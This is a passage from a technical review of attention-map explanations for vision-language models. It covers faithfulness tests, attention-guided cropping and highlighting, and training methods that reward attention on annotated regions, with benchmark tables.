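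### Gradients, contributions and human maps

Other methods start from attention but add information about its effect on the output. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient, gives more influence to heads and layers with a strong effect, and combines the maps of all the words in the response. Words count for more if the model wrote them with high confidence and they relate closely to the prompt.

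Gong and colleagues avoid gradients. They calculate how much each image token adds directly to the score of the next word:

$$c_p = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \alpha_p^{(\ell,h)}\, f^{(\ell,h)}(x_p)\cdot u$$

Here $\alpha_p^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention to image token $p$ in layer $\ell$ and head $h$, $f^{(\ell,h)}(x_p)$ is the vector that this weight multiplies, and $u$ is the output vector for the word. The formula accounts for the vector's length and direction, which a heatmap of weights omits. It leaves out indirect effects, such as an image token changing a text token that later influences the answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps may be less faithful than those from gradients or masking, and chose the method because it is fast enough to use during training.

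Both papers report deletion and insertion tests. Shen used Qwen2.5-VL-32B on questions for which at least three people had marked the important parts of the image. Gong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and their figures here are for 1,000 COCO images. Shen's scores are averages over the first 30% of the image, while Gong and colleagues report the value at 30%, so scores are comparable only within a column.

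| Map | Deletion, 32B (lower is better) | Insertion, 32B (higher is better) | Deletion, 3B | Insertion, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.723 | 0.249 | 0.735 | 0.160 |
| Attention rollout | 0.901 | 0.133 | 0.585 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 | 0.783 | 0.280 |
| Shen's method | 0.617 | 0.424 | – | – |
| Human maps | 0.589 | 0.502 | – | – |
| Token activation | – | – | 0.733 | 0.452 |
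| AttnLRP | – | – | 0.529 | 0.457 |
| Direct contributions | – | – | 0.503 | 0.452 |

Grad-CAM uses gradients at the final layer, and AttnLRP traces the output score backwards through the network. In each paper, the new method beat raw attention by a wide margin on both tests, but on insertion Gong and colleagues' method only matched token activation and AttnLRP.

The ranking of the baselines is less stable. Rollout did much worse than raw attention in Shen's tests and in *AnswerMap*, but much better in tests by Gong and colleagues. The models and tasks differ, and the implementations may too. One such table is not enough evidence for choosing a method, particularly since each paper's own method ranks at or near the top and these two report no results for random deletion.

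Hiding the regions that people marked as important reduced the model's confidence more than hiding the regions its own attention ranked highest. On average, then, the model did depend on sensible parts of the image, and raw attention was a poor guide to them. The human maps may have had a larger effect partly because of their shape, since people tend to mark whole objects, and hiding a whole object leaves fewer clues than hiding scattered patches.

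People and models can also use different evidence for the same correct answer, so a low match with human maps is a weak reason to call a map unfaithful. When asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, people looked at the player, while Shen's map marked the clay and the lines. The rank correlation between Shen's maps and the human ones was only 0.250, though raw attention had a far lower correlation of 0.015.

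Long answers create a further problem, because the model may take evidence from the image early in its reasoning and then rely on its own text. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, add up all the paths by which an image token can influence the response. If $W$ contains the direct influence between every pair of tokens, the total is

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots$$

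where $W^2$ covers paths through one intermediate token, $W^3$ paths through two, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. Suppose a patch has a direct influence of 0.01 on the answer, and also influences ten words of the reasoning by 0.1 each, each of which influences the answer by 0.1. With $\gamma = 1$, the indirect paths add 0.10, ten times the direct effect.

In one example, a police officer's cap was important evidence, but direct influence ranked it 164th of 176 patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image, their method had a deletion score of 0.352 in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.439 for attention rollout and 0.384 for AttnLRP.

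### A map from a module trained to look

Some attention maps pass a deletion test easily. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, added a separate visual grounder module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it writes down what it needs to check. The grounder then attends to the image and returns 32 vectors, which the model reads before continuing. During training, whenever the final answer was correct, the grounder received a reward for matching another vision model's attention.

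Zhu and colleagues masked the regions that the grounder attended to most, using questions from V\*:

| Image | Accuracy on V\* |
|---|---|
| Unmasked | 83.8% |
| Random regions masked | 77.7% |
| Attended regions masked | 36.5% |

Accuracy falls by 6.1 points for random regions and 47.3 points for attended ones. Since the questions are multiple-choice, an accuracy of 36.5% may not be far above guessing. By comparison, accuracy fell by at most 11.3 points when Mann and colleagues masked the most attended 30% of patches.

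Some of this contrast comes from the benchmark. The details in V\* are small and usually appear only once, so there is little redundant evidence, and a random mask will seldom hit the target. The main text doesn't give the mask size, and there is no comparison with the language model's ordinary attention on the same questions.

The result is still strong evidence that the grounder marked what the answers needed. It is not evidence about VLM attention in general, because the grounder only retrieves visual information, and training rewarded it for attending to sensible places. Ordinary attention heads are not restricted to retrieving visual information. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' tests on screenshots, even an enormous boost to the region that attention marked improved clicks only slightly.

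### Closed models and the cost of a map

Occlusion and the strip method need only the probability of the answer's first word, so unlike methods that read attention or gradients, they also work on closed models whose interfaces return that probability. The times in the table are from *AnswerMap*, for one map from Qwen3-VL-4B on an A100 graphics card.

| Method | Passes for one map | Works without internals | Seconds |
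|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 1 forward | No | 0.07 |
| Relative attention | 2 forward | No | – |
| Gradient-weighted attention, one output | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | 0.18 |
| Shen's method | 1 forward, then 1 backward per generated token | No | – |
| Direct contributions | None beyond generating the answer | No | – |
| Strips, 8 by 8 | 16 forward | Yes | 0.41 |
| Occlusion, 8 by 8 | 65 forward | Yes | 1.80 |
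| RISE (thousands of random masks) | 4,000 to 8,000 forward | Yes | – |

The strip method can run on a closed model, GPT-6-sol. For a photograph with two trucks, 16 calls produced a map that covered both, and 58 calls with several grid sizes narrowed the map to the truck in the query. The strip-method paper reports no deletion test on GPT-6-sol, so the method's faithfulness on that model is unknown.

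Anyone can run a deletion test, even when an interface returns only text. They can cover the street sign and ask for the street's name again, then repeat the question with an equally large piece of wall covered instead, as a control. If the answer changes only when the sign is covered, that is better evidence than a heatmap that the model used the sign, though only for that photograph and question.

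## Do attention maps work as a guide for cropping, and can training steady them?

An attention map can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model's answer depended on the region the map marks. A program can crop that region, enlarge it and show it to the model alongside the original image, or it can keep the whole image and darken everything outside the region. Both methods raise accuracy, mainly on questions about small objects and text. Researchers have also trained models to produce maps that work better for this.

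### From a map to a crop

The cropping method of Zhang and colleagues, ViCrop, needs no training. Its main version uses relative attention, the map for the question divided by the map for a generic instruction:

1. Compute relative attention in one layer, chosen beforehand on a small set of TextVQA questions (layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5).
2. Slide windows of several sizes over the image, from one to two times the model's input resolution. For each size, find the position where the values inside the window have the highest sum.
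3. Compare each of these windows with its neighbouring positions, and keep the one whose sum exceeds theirs by the most.
4. Resize the crop to the model's input resolution and add its image tokens to those of the full image.

The third step is needed because a larger window nearly always contains more attention, so the sum alone can't determine the size. A window much smaller or much larger than the bright area loses little attention when it moves slightly, while one that just fits loses a lot.

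The table gives accuracy in percent. DocVQA asks about scanned documents, and A-OKVQA and VQAv2 ask general questions about photographs.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, no crop | LLaVA-1.5, ViCrop | InstructBLIP, no crop | InstructBLIP, ViCrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 42.41 | 62.30 | 35.60 | 42.41 |
| TextVQA | 47.80 | 55.17 | 33.48 | 45.44 |
| DocVQA | 15.97 | 19.63 | 9.20 | 9.95 |
| POPE | 85.27 | 87.25 | 84.89 | 86.64 |
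| A-OKVQA | 59.01 | 60.66 | 60.06 | 61.28 |
| VQAv2 | 75.57 | 76.51 | 76.25 | 76.84 |
| GQA | 60.48 | 60.97 | 49.41 | 49.75 |

Image size explains much of this pattern. V\* images average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, and LLaVA-1.5 shrinks them to 336 by 336, so the smallest crop shows a detail five to seven times larger than the full image does. GQA images average 578 by 482 pixels, so a crop can enlarge a detail at most 1.7 times, and even a perfect map would add little.

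ViCrop also does little for questions about counting and relations, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its single crop. For example, enlarging a street sign doesn't help the model tell whether a bus is to the left of it.

Most of LLaVA-1.5's gain on V\* depends on an extra step. Zhang and colleagues divide each V\* image into blocks smaller than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, make a map for each block and join the maps. Without this step, accuracy was 47.64%, 5.2 points better than with no crop. A small object may disappear when the model shrinks the whole photograph, so it can't be located from the attention map.

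The choice of layer mattered little. On TextVQA, averaging relative attention over all layers gave 55.45% accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 and 44.40% for InstructBLIP, within about a point of the accuracy with the chosen layer. One reason may be that LLaVA-1.5's smallest window covers about a seventh of an average TextVQA image, so the map only has to be roughly right.

ViCrop's attention-guided crops are roughly right but still well short of ideal. Crops around human-drawn boxes raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on most of the same TextVQA questions by about 17 points, more than twice ViCrop's 7.4. Cropping also helps less in a model that accepts higher-resolution images. LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA that does so, gained 3.5 points on TextVQA and 3.7 on V\*.

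### Highlighting without enlarging

Liu and colleagues, who described "seeing but not believing", keep the whole image and darken the parts with little attention:

1. Average the attention of the profiled layers at the position where the answer begins.
2. If a patch is more than ten times as bright as its brightest neighbour, replace its value with the average of its neighbours.
3. Blur the map, so that the highlight has soft edges.
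4. Darken the image according to the map, and ask the question again with a prompt that mentions the highlighted region.

If $I$ is a pixel's original value and $\tilde e$ is the map's value there, the new pixel is

$$\hat I = \bigl(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde e\bigr)\, I$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting in their experiments, a pixel keeps its full brightness where the map is 1 and loses half of it where the map is 0. A wrong map therefore dims the evidence but doesn't remove it.

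Liu and colleagues tested eight models on four datasets that require reading text. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Source of the map | Original image | Highlighted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Itself | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.8 |
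| Gemma-3-4B | Itself | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |

Four of the models used another model's map because extracting their own attention took too much memory.

The gains are consistent, but the prompt may account for some of them. It instructs the model to use only words from the picture, especially highlighted ones, which could help on its own when most answers are text in the picture. Liu and colleagues tested a plain instruction to focus on the relevant evidence, and it changed accuracy by less than one point in every model, but it didn't restrict the model to words from the picture. A better control would combine the new prompt with a highlight in a random place.

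The form of the highlight matters too. In an ablation, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.3% without the blurring step and to 70.9% without the filter for isolated patches. Very strong darkening also lowered accuracy because it removed too much of the surrounding picture. The benefit varied by dataset, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B gaining 6.7 points on receipts but 2.8 on DocVQA. The questions in all four datasets mainly ask for text from a particular part of the image, so the results don't show how highlighting affects questions about the arrangement of objects in a scene, where dimming could easily hide information needed for the answer.

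### Did the first answer use the region?

These gains aren't evidence that the model was already using the marked region. The largest gain from highlighting, 11.1 points, went to LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but its highlights came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention, so they don't show where LLaVA-NeXT looked.

Crops chosen without the answering model's attention can also help. When Zhang and colleagues chose crops using CLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text, InstructBLIP's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 33.48% to 39.61%, a gain about half as large as ViCrop's. On V\*, ViCrop's maps come from separate passes over blocks of the image, not from the pass that produced the first answer.

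A helpful crop or highlight is therefore evidence that the map found useful pixels. To learn whether the first answer had used them, a researcher would have to run a deletion test on the original, uncropped image. BLIP-2, for example, read "moma" as "ama". If it still answered "ama" with the word hidden, its first answer would have come from somewhere else. If hiding the word changed the answer but hiding other regions did not, the model had probably used the word and misread it.

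### Training attention into one layer

ViCrop and highlighting use a model's attention without changing it. ConFoThinking, a system by Wu and colleagues, uses training to make the attention easier to read. It trains both the model that writes the cue and supplies the heatmap, and the detector that draws the crop box.

The training set for the cue-writing model has 48,640 examples, nearly all from an existing dataset whose reasoning texts contain box coordinates. GPT-5 rewrote these texts, replacing the coordinates with a one-sentence cue describing what to look at. For most of the examples, its instructions were to leave colours, numbers and any text visible in the image out of the cue, so that the cue would not give away the answer. Wu and colleagues kept the original boxes as labels.

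The model learns to write the cue in the usual way, by predicting the next token. A second term in the loss rewards attention inside the box:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - 0.003\,\log s^{(\ell)}(R)$$

Here $s^{(\ell)}(R)$ is the concentration score of the annotated box in one fixed layer, measured from the cue's tokens. For Qwen3-VL-8B this is layer 22, which had the highest average score before training. Because of the logarithm, raising the street sign's score from 2.4 to 4.8 reduces the loss by as much as raising a score from 1 to 2. The term doesn't depend on how much total attention the image receives, so the model can reduce the term by redistributing a tiny amount of attention.

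The detector's only inputs are the heatmap, grids that encode each position's coordinates, and a mask for padding. It outputs the centre, width and height of a single box. Wu and colleagues trained it on heatmaps from the fine-tuned model, paired with the annotated boxes, so it can learn to correct regular faults in the maps. For instance, if the heatmaps tend to mark only the middle of an object, it can learn to draw a larger box.

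After training, layer 22 had the highest score for 63.7% of the VisCoT examples, up from 19.3%. Part of the increase may come from the query text, since the 63.7% was measured with the generated cue and the 19.3% may have been measured with a different text.

The table gives accuracy on V\*:

| Version | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 84.3 | 76.4 |
| Crop, no attention loss | 88.0 | 81.2 |
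| Crop, attention loss in one layer | 92.1 | 86.9 |
| Crop, attention loss in three layers | 91.1 | – |
| Crop, attention loss in five layers | 90.6 | – |

V\* has 191 questions, so the attention loss added 8 correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is modest evidence, but both models improved. The evidence that one layer works better than several is much weaker. Wu and colleagues suggest that averaging layers brings back attention from outside the target, but compared with using one layer, averaging three gave only two fewer correct answers and averaging five gave only three fewer. They also used the same sets of layers for training and for reading the map, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one layer is trained and then averaged with its neighbours.

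Qwen3-VL-8B scored 86.4% when it used its zoom tool and wrote the coordinates itself. ConFoThinking uses the same base model but had extra training on annotated boxes, so a fairer comparison would be with Qwen3-VL-8B trained on the same boxes to write coordinates.

Some of the older methods in Wu and colleagues' comparison are at a greater disadvantage. They list ViCrop at 62.3% on V\*, which matches Zhang and colleagues' result with LLaVA-1.5. That model scores 42.4% without a crop, while Qwen3-VL-8B scores 84.3%. The 30-point gap between ViCrop and ConFoThinking is therefore weak evidence about which way of choosing a crop is better. ViCrop added more points to its base model, though it also had more room to improve. ZoomEye, which searches the image by zooming in step by step, scored 90.6%, three fewer correct answers than ConFoThinking, but took about four times as long.

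### Rewarding attention during reinforcement learning

Other researchers train the model's attention to improve its answers without cropping. Two of these methods use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each question, scores them and makes the model more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average.

Ou and colleagues used about 16,000 examples from GQA and 4,000 about charts and other structured images. They first find the 30% of generated tokens at which the model was least certain what to write. They then measure the concentration score $s$ of the annotated region from those tokens, in the last layer. The reward is $R_a$, the score they used to compare models, stretched to run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1:

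$$r = 2R_a - 1 = \frac{s^2-1}{s^2+1}$$

A score of 1 gives a reward of 0, a score of 2.4 gives 0.70 and a score of 4.8 gives 0.92, so the reward levels off once attention clearly favours the target. The only other reward is for following the required format, so a wrong answer can receive as much reward as a correct one.

GRPO also acts on attention only indirectly, whereas Wu and colleagues' loss adjusts the attention weights directly. GRPO makes whole answers more likely if they came with high attention on the target. The model could therefore increase its reward by attending more closely to the sign or by writing more words that refer to it.

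The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks. All the trained versions also had the format reward.

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.64 | 50.49 |
| Correct answers | 60.92 | 53.32 |
| Attention | 63.96 | 53.77 |
| Both | 64.27 | 54.10 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, rewarding attention worked better than rewarding correct answers, while for InternVL3.5-8B the two were almost equal. (In Ou and colleagues' main results, the attention-trained Qwen model has a higher average, 65.70.) The choice of tokens mattered, as the Qwen average was only 60.51 when the reward covered all generated tokens.

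The attention reward unexpectedly helped Qwen3-VL-8B more with mathematics than with finding small details. On We-Math, a benchmark of mathematics questions with diagrams, its score rose from 52.64% to 64.83%, although the training data contained no mathematics. On V\*, which tests finding small details, it gave only two more correct answers, and InternVL3.5-8B gave two fewer. Ou and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B could already do the mathematics but had been misreading the diagrams. That is plausible, and the small change on V\* also makes sense if resolution is the limit there, because better attention adds no pixels. But they don't report a run that rewarded attention to a random box, which would show whether the location mattered.

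Saliency-R1, the system of Gong and colleagues, rewards a different map. It starts from their measure of how much each image token adds directly to the score of a word, and follows that influence from the image through the reasoning to the answer. If $A_{vt}$ holds the attention weights between image tokens and reasoning tokens, and $A_{ta}$ those between reasoning tokens and answer tokens, the weights for the combined path are

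$$\tilde A_{va} = A_{vt}\,A_{ta}$$

The reward is the share of the resulting map that lies inside the annotated box, plus one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. A high share is easier to reach when the box is large, but this shouldn't distort training much because GRPO compares answers to the same question about the same image.

Gong and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 273,000 reasoning examples, then trained it with the rewards on 8,080 annotated examples. The table shows how well the maps matched the boxes on held-out examples.

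| Version | Brightest point in the box | Share of the map in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.49% | 19.26% |
| Fine-tuned only | 29.04% | 23.65% |
| Plus rewards for accuracy and format | 32.58% | 25.32% |
| Plus reward for the map | 38.63% | 30.08% |

The map reward accounts for 6 of the 14 points gained in the first column. The other 8 came from training that never used the boxes. Even in the final model, the brightest point on the attention map fell outside the box for most examples.

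The effect on answers was smaller. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the full system scored 1.5 points higher than the version without the map reward. Its largest gain over the original model was on SalBench, a test of noticing conspicuous visual features, where it rose from 49.1% to 63.7%. Fine-tuning alone reached 57.1% on that test. On MMBench, a general benchmark, the full system scored a point below the original model. When Gong and colleagues rewarded only the map, leaving out accuracy and format, the average was 0.6 points below the full system's. Replacing their map with ordinary attention still beat having no map reward, but by less than their map did.

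### Does trained attention explain the model?

Training a model to put its attention inside a box can make it an excellent detector, but its map doesn't necessarily explain how the original model answers. The 63.7% of examples that peak at layer 22 reflect what Wu and colleagues trained the layer to do. A different model writes the final answer in their system, so even a perfect heatmap might show nothing about how that model used the image.

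In Saliency-R1 and in Ou and colleagues' system, the trained model writes the answer, so its attention could affect that answer. Gong and colleagues' deletion tests don't show whether it does, because they ran them on the model before training. One way to find out is to block attention to the target in the trained layer and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from blocking an equally large region elsewhere. The same test on the original model gives a baseline. Suppose blocking the target lowers accuracy by two points more than blocking the other region, both before and after training, although the concentration score has tripled. Training would then have made the map clearer without making the answers depend more on attention to the target. If the gap grew to ten points after training, the answers would depend more on that attention.

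A different test can show whether the trained map is a guide to the original model. A researcher would collect images on which the two models' maps mark different regions, hide each region in turn, and ask the original model the question each time. If hiding the trained map's region changes more answers, that map is the better guide to what the original model depends on, even though that model never produced it. If hiding the original map's region changes more answers, training has made the map match the annotations better but made it a worse guide to the original model.
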